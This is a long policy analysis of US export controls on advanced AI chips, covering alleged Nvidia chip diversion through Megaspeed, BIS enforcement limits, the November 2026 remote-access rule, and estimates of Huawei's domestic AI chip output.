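Megaspeed denies breaking any export rules. *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) quotes the company as saying that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia over six months found no evidence of illegal transfers. The company also says Alice Huang has had no role there since August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). Nvidia says the smuggling claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked" in 2025. Jensen Huang said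 in October 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed deployed (*Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*, 2026). His statement is compatible with Bloomberg's findings, because even a complete count of installed chips would leave out any that Megaspeed had imported but never installed.

The Business Times reports that criticism of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang from both parties pushed lawmakers to back three export control bills that had been in preparation for months.

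### Why BIS struggles to stop diversion

BIS is a small agency that controls exports of everything from machine tools to missile parts. Its budget was about $191 million a year through fiscal 2025, while Megaspeed alone bought Nvidia hardware worth 24 times that. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since given the agency more money, but new staff need time to learn the work.

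An exporter usually deals with only the first buyer. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the servers went from the manufacturer to a Southeast Asian company, then through a network of brokers to customers in China. Each resale puts another company, often in another country, between the exporter and the user. US prosecutors also have to show that the people they charge knew where the chips were going. Dealers have good reason to take the risk because smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI.

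Inspections are rare, and an inspector sees a data center only on the day of the visit. The Supermicro defendants allegedly kept non-working copies of servers for inspectors to count after the real ones had left for China, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). Even a good inspection may not lead to action for a long time. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after inspecting it.

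The two departments' joint statement describes an "extremely strong track record", with 17 defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration. Prosecutions can break up a network and frighten others, but they rarely recover the chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, reviewed six months of government records and concluded that the cases it found almost certainly understate the true volume of smuggling.

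The government has tried to get earlier warning of smuggling. The November 2026 rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. In May the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

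### Checking where a chip is

Another proposal is to have the chips help prove where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 400 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot make the signal travel faster, and delaying the reply only makes the chip look farther away. A server impersonating the chip could not answer, because it would not have the chip's key.

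The test can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. A failed test is less informative, because a slow reply may come from a congested network, and a chip that does not reply may be broken, switched off or in China. BIS would still know which data centers to inspect first. The test does not identify who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting one. It also would not help with most chips already smuggled, because their owners have no reason to install the necessary software.

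The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, but not necessarily this test. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version, would also accept periodic audits or a certification from an American company that runs the chips. Those options are easier to introduce but have some of the same weaknesses as today's inspections. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page, and in December it was part of the defense bill, which had not yet passed.

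Supporters of verification say it would let the United States export more chips with less risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that without it, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers toward Chinese chips and looser rules that allow more smuggling.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's public objection has been about security. It argued in August 2025 that kill switches or backdoors in chips would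 create weaknesses that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. A location check does not need a kill switch, but any added code that answers outside messages has to be secured.

Beijing has raised a similar objection. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. If Congress makes tracking compulsory, that denial will be less convincing in China, and Chinese officials will have another reason to block licensed chips like the H200. Smugglers' customers, who don't need Beijing's approval, might then be more willing than lawful buyers to use American chips.

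## Chinese use of chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use American AI chips without bringing them into China. It can have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips and run them abroad, or rent time on another company's chips.

### Why renting was not an export

Under US export controls, an exporter needs a license to send a controlled item abroad, to send it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country to a new user or for a new use. A customer who rents an H100 in Johor does none of these things. The chip stays in its rack, and the customer sends it a program and data and receives the results over the internet.

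BIS settled on this reading long before it controlled AI chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations. It reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. Similarly, BIS did not consider it an export when a company let foreigners run a program on its American server but not download it.

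This left a large gap for AI training, because a developer can train a model on a cluster abroad and copy the finished weights to China over a network or on a hard drive. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They planned to use rented Nvidia servers there to build a model they could take home.

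BIS knew about the gap and, in its October 2023 rule, asked the public how to deal with Chinese customers of cloud companies. In May 2025 it warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew that a Chinese customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Neither step affected ordinary commercial rentals.

Renting gives a chip's owner some power that a seller lacks, because the owner can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an H200 that has been sold to a buyer in China. This power matters most while a model is still in training, because once the customer has the weights, it can run the model on other chips.

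### Chips bought by foreign subsidiaries

The headquarters rule was meant to close the other route, but for about a year some exporters doubted that it still covered the most powerful chips.

The doubt came from how BIS had arranged its regulations. In November 2023 it put the headquarters rule, which then covered every controlled AI chip, in a section on prohibited end users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, moved the part about the most powerful chips to a different section and made it part of its new license requirement. The part about less powerful chips stayed where it was.

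On May 13, 2025, two days before the scheme was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. An exporter could then reason that the headquarters rule for powerful chips had become part of the scheme, so BIS would not enforce that rule either. On this reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would have needed a license for a weaker AI chip but not for a Blackwell.

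No one can have intended that, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected it a year later. Its guidance of May 31, 2026 stated that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and had applied throughout. The decision not to enforce the worldwide scheme did not cover chips for companies headquartered in China or the other restricted countries.

The guidance said that, "until further notice", genuine data center operators who were otherwise following the rules did not have to stop using or servicing chips already in place. BIS also reminded exporters how to report their own violations, which suggests it thought some had shipped chips without the required licenses, though it did not estimate how many.

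Even with perfect enforcement, Chinese companies could easily get around the headquarters rule by renting chips. If ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy a cluster, a Malaysian company could buy it and rent it to ByteDance.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Data centers have not had to disclose how their Chinese customers use American chips, so much of the evidence comes from journalists' reports on individual deals. Some of these deals are very small. In 2024 Reuters found a tender document showing that Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s. At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent six or seven H100s for three months.

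Some deals give Chinese companies access to enough chips abroad to matter for training. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data center in Jakarta, with the Shanghai AI startup INF Tech as the customer. The next month the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using much of the capacity of an Osaka data center that had about 15,000 Blackwells and was owned by the Japanese company Datasection. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud.

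Those chips, about 53,000 in all, have the same total processing performance (TPP) as roughly 120,000 H100s. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the three deals could give Chinese companies more computing power than the 60,000 to 80,000 H200s Nvidia had probably sold them under license by late October. They would still amount to less than a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips.

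These three cases are a weak basis for estimating the total. Journalists tend to find the largest and most controversial deals, and others have surely gone unreported. A planned cluster may also never be built, and a customer may use only part of one. But the cases do show that renting had become a major source of compute for Chinese developers, and that it gave them access to Blackwells, which BIS would not license for sale to China.

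### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, would let BIS control remote access to chips. BIS could then require a license for a foreign customer to use a controlled chip over a network, even if the chip never moved.

The bill still needed the Senate's approval, and it was not among the three export control bills that The Business Times listed in the December defense package. BIS went ahead without the bill. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the earlier chip rules. BIS therefore had to regulate renting through a rule that was legally about moving chips.

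### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS released the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it, with comments due by January 19, 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.

The main provision, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the supplier knows the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding questions. Chip exporters and data centers have to investigate their customers and anyone who indirectly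 owns or controls those customers.

The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data center in Thailand buys H100s for Thai customers and later starts renting a large number of them to Alibaba, BIS treats the change in use as a transfer that needs a license. The center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

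US export rules also often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American content. Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers cannot use this exemption for chips they know are going to a prohibited data center, so the rule still covers American chips built into a foreign-made server.

The rule seems to leave out chips inside the United States. If a Chinese company rents H100s in Virginia, nobody exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Wiley observes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not abandoned it. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such a rental because it would not require a chip to move or change its use.

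BIS will review license applications case by case, so it has no presumption for or against a Singaporean company that wants to buy H200s and rent them to Alibaba. Under the headquarters rule, however, BIS presumes that it will refuse a license if Alibaba wants to install its own H200s in Singapore. The difference is odd, but there is a case for it, since a Singaporean owner could cut Alibaba off. Without a presumption, the effect on rentals depends on how many licenses BIS grants.

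### What the threshold allows

A "significant volume" of computing power is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. To find the equivalent number of H100s, divide by the TPP of one chip:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 chips.

For the faster B200, the number is about 333. If 758 H100s run for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they perform

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

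That is 70 percent of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, but less than half a percent of the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4. A developer limited to 758 H100s would need about 53 years to complete a run of that size. Frontier runs have probably grown since Grok 4.

The reported rentals and two training runs compare with the threshold as follows:

| Cluster | Chips | TPP (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
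|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rental without a license | 758 H100s | 12 | 1 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 | 2.7 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,300 Blackwells | 83 | 7 |
| Tencent, Osaka | 15,000 Blackwells | 540 | 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwells | 1,300 | 108 |
| Enough for Grok 4 in three months | 160,000 H100s | 2,500 | 211 |

The table counts each Blackwell as a B200 and assumes that the Chinese customer uses the whole cluster. The threshold covers all three rentals, Tencent's and ByteDance's by a wide margin, but exempts universities and most startups. If BIS wants to keep Chinese developers from training frontier models on rented chips, its limit is sensible, perhaps even cautious.

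The limit will nevertheless constrain developers less over time. TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer uses them, so a developer could run 758 H100s for nine months instead of three and perform 7 × 10^24 operations, twice as many as V3 took. Better methods also make each operation more useful. If training efficiency has tripled each year, a run of 2.3 × 10^24 operations in late 2026 is equivalent to about 2 × 10^25 operations in late 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. A developer could therefore train a considerably better model than V3 without exceeding the limit, although small runs may not benefit fully from the latest methods.

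A customer might also try to split a large rental among several data centers, each below the limit. To prevent this, the rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit.

This should work fairly well against large training runs, because their chips need fast connections, which are evidence that the sites are linked. It works less well against uses that are easy to divide. For example, a developer could run separate experiments or generate trial answers for reinforcement learning at ten unconnected sites. Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding sites together. It advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

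### Recommender systems and existing customers

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos a social media app shows or the products an online shop suggests. BIS judged that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters most to companies such as ByteDance, which runs apps that depend on recommendations and also develops large language models.

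Chinese use of chips in other countries will be hard to police because the same chips can train a recommender system during the day and a language model at night. The data center operator may be able to tell which is running from the customer's software or from how the chips exchange data, but cloud companies usually promise not to look closely at what their customers run. BIS has trouble inspecting data centers for missing chips, and is even less able to check what the chips are being used for.

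Data centers that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This wording is weaker than a plain prohibition, and BIS may have chosen it because a center that keeps an existing customer does not move a chip or change its use. Losing access to new Nvidia chips would still be a serious threat to most cloud companies.

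Morrison Foerster also says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deals that gave Chinese companies remote access. This matters to companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. In Wiley's view, US export controls before the new rule did not bar data centers from offering remote access to customers in places to which the chips could not be shipped without a license.

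### The five countries and the chip factories

Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. For example, a shipment to a Malaysian cloud company with only Malaysian customers requires a license, though it required none the week before. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

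Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which involve monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Microsoft can thus equip a data center in Johor more easily than a local rival. But the exemption applies only to the license requirement for the five countries, so an American cloud company would still seem to need a license to rent more than 758 H100s there to a Chinese developer.

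BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It threatens them with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. It can also put the companies involved on the Entity List. These threats give governments in Southeast Asia a reason to inspect data centers themselves, and those governments have far more inspectors in the region than BIS does.

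The rule also blocks another way to get compute abroad, designing an AI chip and having a foreign factory make it. Under the checks BIS introduced in January 2025, chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways they can do so, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS wants more oversight of companies that would use factories in third countries to get around its controls. Without this change, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia chips in Singapore might have set up a design firm there and ordered its own AI chips.

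### The dispute between Bessent and Lutnick

The rule came out during an unusually public fight in President Trump's cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted tougher action against companies suspected of passing chips to China, starting with Megaspeed, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly resisted.

*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Bessent asked Lutnick at a White House meeting on November 5 why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and that Lutnick said he would look into it. The Commerce Department had added no company to the list in more than a year. Most of the details come from anonymous officials who spoke to Axios, and a department spokesperson said that the two secretaries "had no such conversation".

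*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon, where Lutnick warned Trump that the restrictions would start a trade war with China. The others, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, disagreed, and Trump told them to go ahead with the restrictions, as he had in May and August. Lutnick then offered to come back with options, and nothing had happened six days later.

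Bessent confirmed part of this on November 13, when he told CNBC that Treasury and several other departments had favored listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*. He added that his deputy had been pressing the matter, according to the Associated Press story by Catalini and Rugaber, *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*. His remarks and the Axios reports were about Megaspeed and diversion, not remote access, so they don't show that Lutnick opposed the rule on renting.

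Three days after the interview, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule and said that Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The statement has at least two plausible explanations. Treasury and the White House may have lost patience and drafted the rule themselves, or the Commerce Department may have wanted to distance itself from a measure that would anger China and American chip companies. The evidence is mixed. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cites two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was finishing the rule, and suggests that it could help the department answer its critics.

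The rule's effect will depend more on who applies it than on who wrote it. BIS still handles licensing, and case-by-case review gives its officials wide discretion. If Lutnick's Commerce Department is as reluctant to confront China as its critics say, it could approve many large rentals without changing the rule.

### Reactions to the rule

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he says that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of Blackwells, but the administration had been licensing sales of H200s to China since the start of the year.

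The companies affected had little time to prepare. Morrison Foerster writes that some provisions were expected, but that the unexpected ones would have major effects on many industries. It urges data center operators, cloud companies, chip designers and factories to review their customers and contracts promptly.

Beijing has reasons to welcome the rule as well as oppose it, despite Lutnick's warning of a trade war. The Chinese government objects to US chip controls in general, and the rule threatens the access of China's leading AI companies to Blackwells, which they cannot replace with domestic chips. But those companies can rent chips abroad without the import approval that the National Development and Reform Commission requires for each H200 purchase. If they lose that option, they will probably shift some of their spending to Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, as Beijing wants.

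Singapore's government responded on November 16 that it did "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with US authorities (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom.

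Malaysia has more at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. Its government said that data centers there must comply with the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth.

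## How many AI chips China can make itself

Chinese companies that cannot import, smuggle or rent enough American chips have to buy Chinese ones. The most common are Ascend chips from Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei produced 507,000 of them in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. In *Huawei's roadmap to 2031*, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million in 2026, but calculates that their total computing power will be less than 4 percent of that of the chips Nvidia makes that year.

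### Lithography and yield

A chip factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch the pattern and deposit new material. The factory then cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.

The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength lets them print very fine lines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, relies on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It prints finer lines with them by splitting a pattern over several exposures, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects.

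SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, so it expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through that year. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, but it had not yet made a working chip.

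SMIC also has to throw away many of the dies it makes. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, the yield (the share of dies that work) is

yield = e^(−area × defect density).

Large dies suffer most. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimeters, for which it assumes a yield of 70 percent. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter, and the same density gives:

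| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% |
| Largest practical die | 800 | 12% |

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and the 950, its 2026 chip, each contain two dies. At these yields, SMIC would use about 7,500 square millimeters of wafer for each working pair of 910C dies, but only 2,300 for each pair of 950 dies. This is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller, even though that made the chip weaker. The 950 does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, and the 910C about three-quarters as fast. SemiAnalysis adds that SMIC gives little of its capacity to Ascend chips because phone processors are better business, though SMIC could change this quickly.

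### The dies from Taiwan

Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to what SMIC can make, because TSMC made many of the dies. McGuire writes in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Huawei concealed its role by ordering through other companies. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through one of them, the chip designer Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei.

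By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs, an older chip with a single die, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Those chips needed

2 × 907,000 + 600,000 ≈ 2.4 million dies.

In theory, the dies from Taiwan would have been enough for all of them. SMIC did make some, but outsiders don't know how many. The Ascend 950 will be a much better test of SMIC, because Huawei designed it after losing access to TSMC.

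### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI considers HBM the tightest limit on Huawei's production in 2026. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, just before the American controls took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only now starting to produce HBM in quantity. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028.

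Epoch forecast Huawei's 2026 output by calculating how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column below gives Epoch's figures in H100 equivalents, counting each 950 as about 0.5 H100s and each 910C as about 0.76.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
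| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch's own total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The figures for smuggled memory are the least certain. Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls them highly speculative.

Huawei works around the shortage by saving its HBM for the 950DT, which has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. The 950PR has only 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half as much as an H100. That is tolerable when a model reads a user's question, because the chip can process all the words at once, but it makes writing the answer slow.

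### Packaging and software

Packaging is one of China's stronger steps. Chinese firms such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign companies for decades, and they can still buy most of the tools they need. But Huawei is about to ask much more of them. It plans to make its 2028 chip, the Ascend 970, four times as fast as the 950, while SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. The remaining factor of

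4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3

has to come mainly from putting more silicon into each package, and a failed package then wastes more good dies. From 2030 Huawei also wants to stack dies on top of one another in its AI chips, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to do the same in 2028, with denser dies.

Software determines how much of a chip's speed a developer can use. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers couldn't get a training run to finish. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers also found the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100, which is less than its specifications suggest.

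Huawei's software seems to be getting better. According to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek said in April 2026 that it had optimized its V4 model for Ascend, and Reuters later reported that the company had used Ascend chips for some of the training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Software is the limit on Huawei most likely to ease quickly, because export controls don't stop Huawei from improving it and every developer who has to use an Ascend helps find the faults.

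### Why controls on machines may matter more than controls on chips

Blocking a lithography machine deprives China of more chips than blocking a shipment of finished chips, because the machine would have kept making them for many years. Machines are also harder to smuggle. ASML sells a few hundred lithography systems a year, each about the size of a bus, to a small number of customers who need its parts and engineers to keep them running. HBM, like finished chips, is easier to smuggle because a stack is tiny, and buyers can also hoard it. The 13 million stacks bought in late 2024 delayed the effect of the HBM controls by more than a year.

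BIS restricted equipment for making advanced chips in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023. McGuire blames these controls for keeping SMIC at 7 nanometers, and Epoch AI agrees that they limit both the number and the quality of Huawei's chips. The case is strongest for lithography, because China has had plenty of money, engineers and customers, yet SMIC still can't match the transistor density that TSMC reached with EUV machines.

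The equipment controls have large gaps, though. Toolmakers can sell many kinds of machine to anyone in China except a few named companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The report recommends country-wide bans instead. American firms may not service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

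### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, introduced in both chambers in April 2026, would close some of these gaps. It would write the existing equipment controls into law and give allied countries 150 days to adopt equivalent ones, including a ban on servicing. If they refused, the United States would use the foreign direct product rule to control their companies' machines. The House version would also ban sales of immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, to any buyer in China. Lawmakers removed a similar ban on certain etching tools during committee review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

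The final text of the pending defense bill, released on December 8, contains a softer version. McGuire said it would still require a ban on using American technology in several important tools that China can now buy, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister was traveling to Washington that week to try to stop the measure.

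Some experts think China's most advanced factories would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. ChinaTalk is more skeptical, because many of the engineers who maintain the machines in China are Chinese and SMIC could hire them. Spare parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers inside lithography machines, which wear out. A Beijing company might be able to supply the lasers, but if the lithography machines themselves failed, China would have nothing comparable to replace them with. Chinese toolmakers are already close to making etching and deposition tools good enough for advanced chips.

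### How Huawei's output compares with Nvidia's

McGuire published his estimates in December 2025 for the Council on Foreign Relations. He multiplied the performance of each chip on the two companies' roadmaps by the number he expected each company to make. The widely quoted series of 5, 4 and 2 percent comes from his high scenario for Huawei.

| Huawei's compute output as a share of Nvidia's | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
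|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high scenario | 5% | 4% | 2% | |
| McGuire, median scenario | | Under 3% | 1% | |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | | Under 4% | | |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | | 0.5% | | 1% |

The high scenario has so far been closer to the truth. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the median figure and four times what the Commerce Department had predicted that June. SemiAnalysis puts the number at 805,000. Forecasters may be underestimating Huawei's production again, but even if they are, Nvidia would still be far ahead. To reach even a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2026, Huawei would have to make about 4.6 million Ascend 950s.

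Epoch's estimate of 1 percent through 2028 counts only chips with Chinese HBM. It leaves out Huawei's 950PR, whose slower memory probably also comes from China. Including the 950PR would bring Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

Epoch also shows why more memory would not be enough. It breaks down Nvidia's lead over the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power each gets from a gigabyte of it:

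2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China catches up quickly in memory, but Nvidia's chips improve so much in the meantime that the overall gap only halves. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

Epoch attributes about 80 percent of China's AI chip production, measured by computing power, to Huawei, so the national total for 2026 would be around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

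### Huawei's plans and the more optimistic forecasts

A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*). The best argument for this view is that Huawei can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Liao argues that analysts should compare whole systems instead of single chips (*Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*). Huawei plans to ship a system this year that links 8,192 Ascend 950s, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. In arithmetic speed, the Huawei system equals about 4,100 H100s, while a rack of B300s equals about 180.

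Fast links help a developer use more of the chips' combined speed, but they don't give Huawei more chips. The system needs 114 times as many chips as the rack to do 23 times as much arithmetic. Its distant chips also have to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this slows them down.

DeepSeek reportedly plans a cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). That would take half of the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. On paper, the cluster would match about 80,000 H100s and could repeat Grok 4's training run in six months.

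In a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch assumed that Chinese memory makers would increase their HBM capacity 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That would still be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, and China could do a great deal with that much compute even if the United States had far more.

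### What satellite images show at Horinger

Huawei's large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives a partial check on these production estimates. Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images. The units must remove all the heat the computers produce, so their capacity shows roughly how much power the computers can use. Four buildings had the dense cooling that AI chips need, with room for 286 megawatts of equipment. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapor suggested that three of the four were running.

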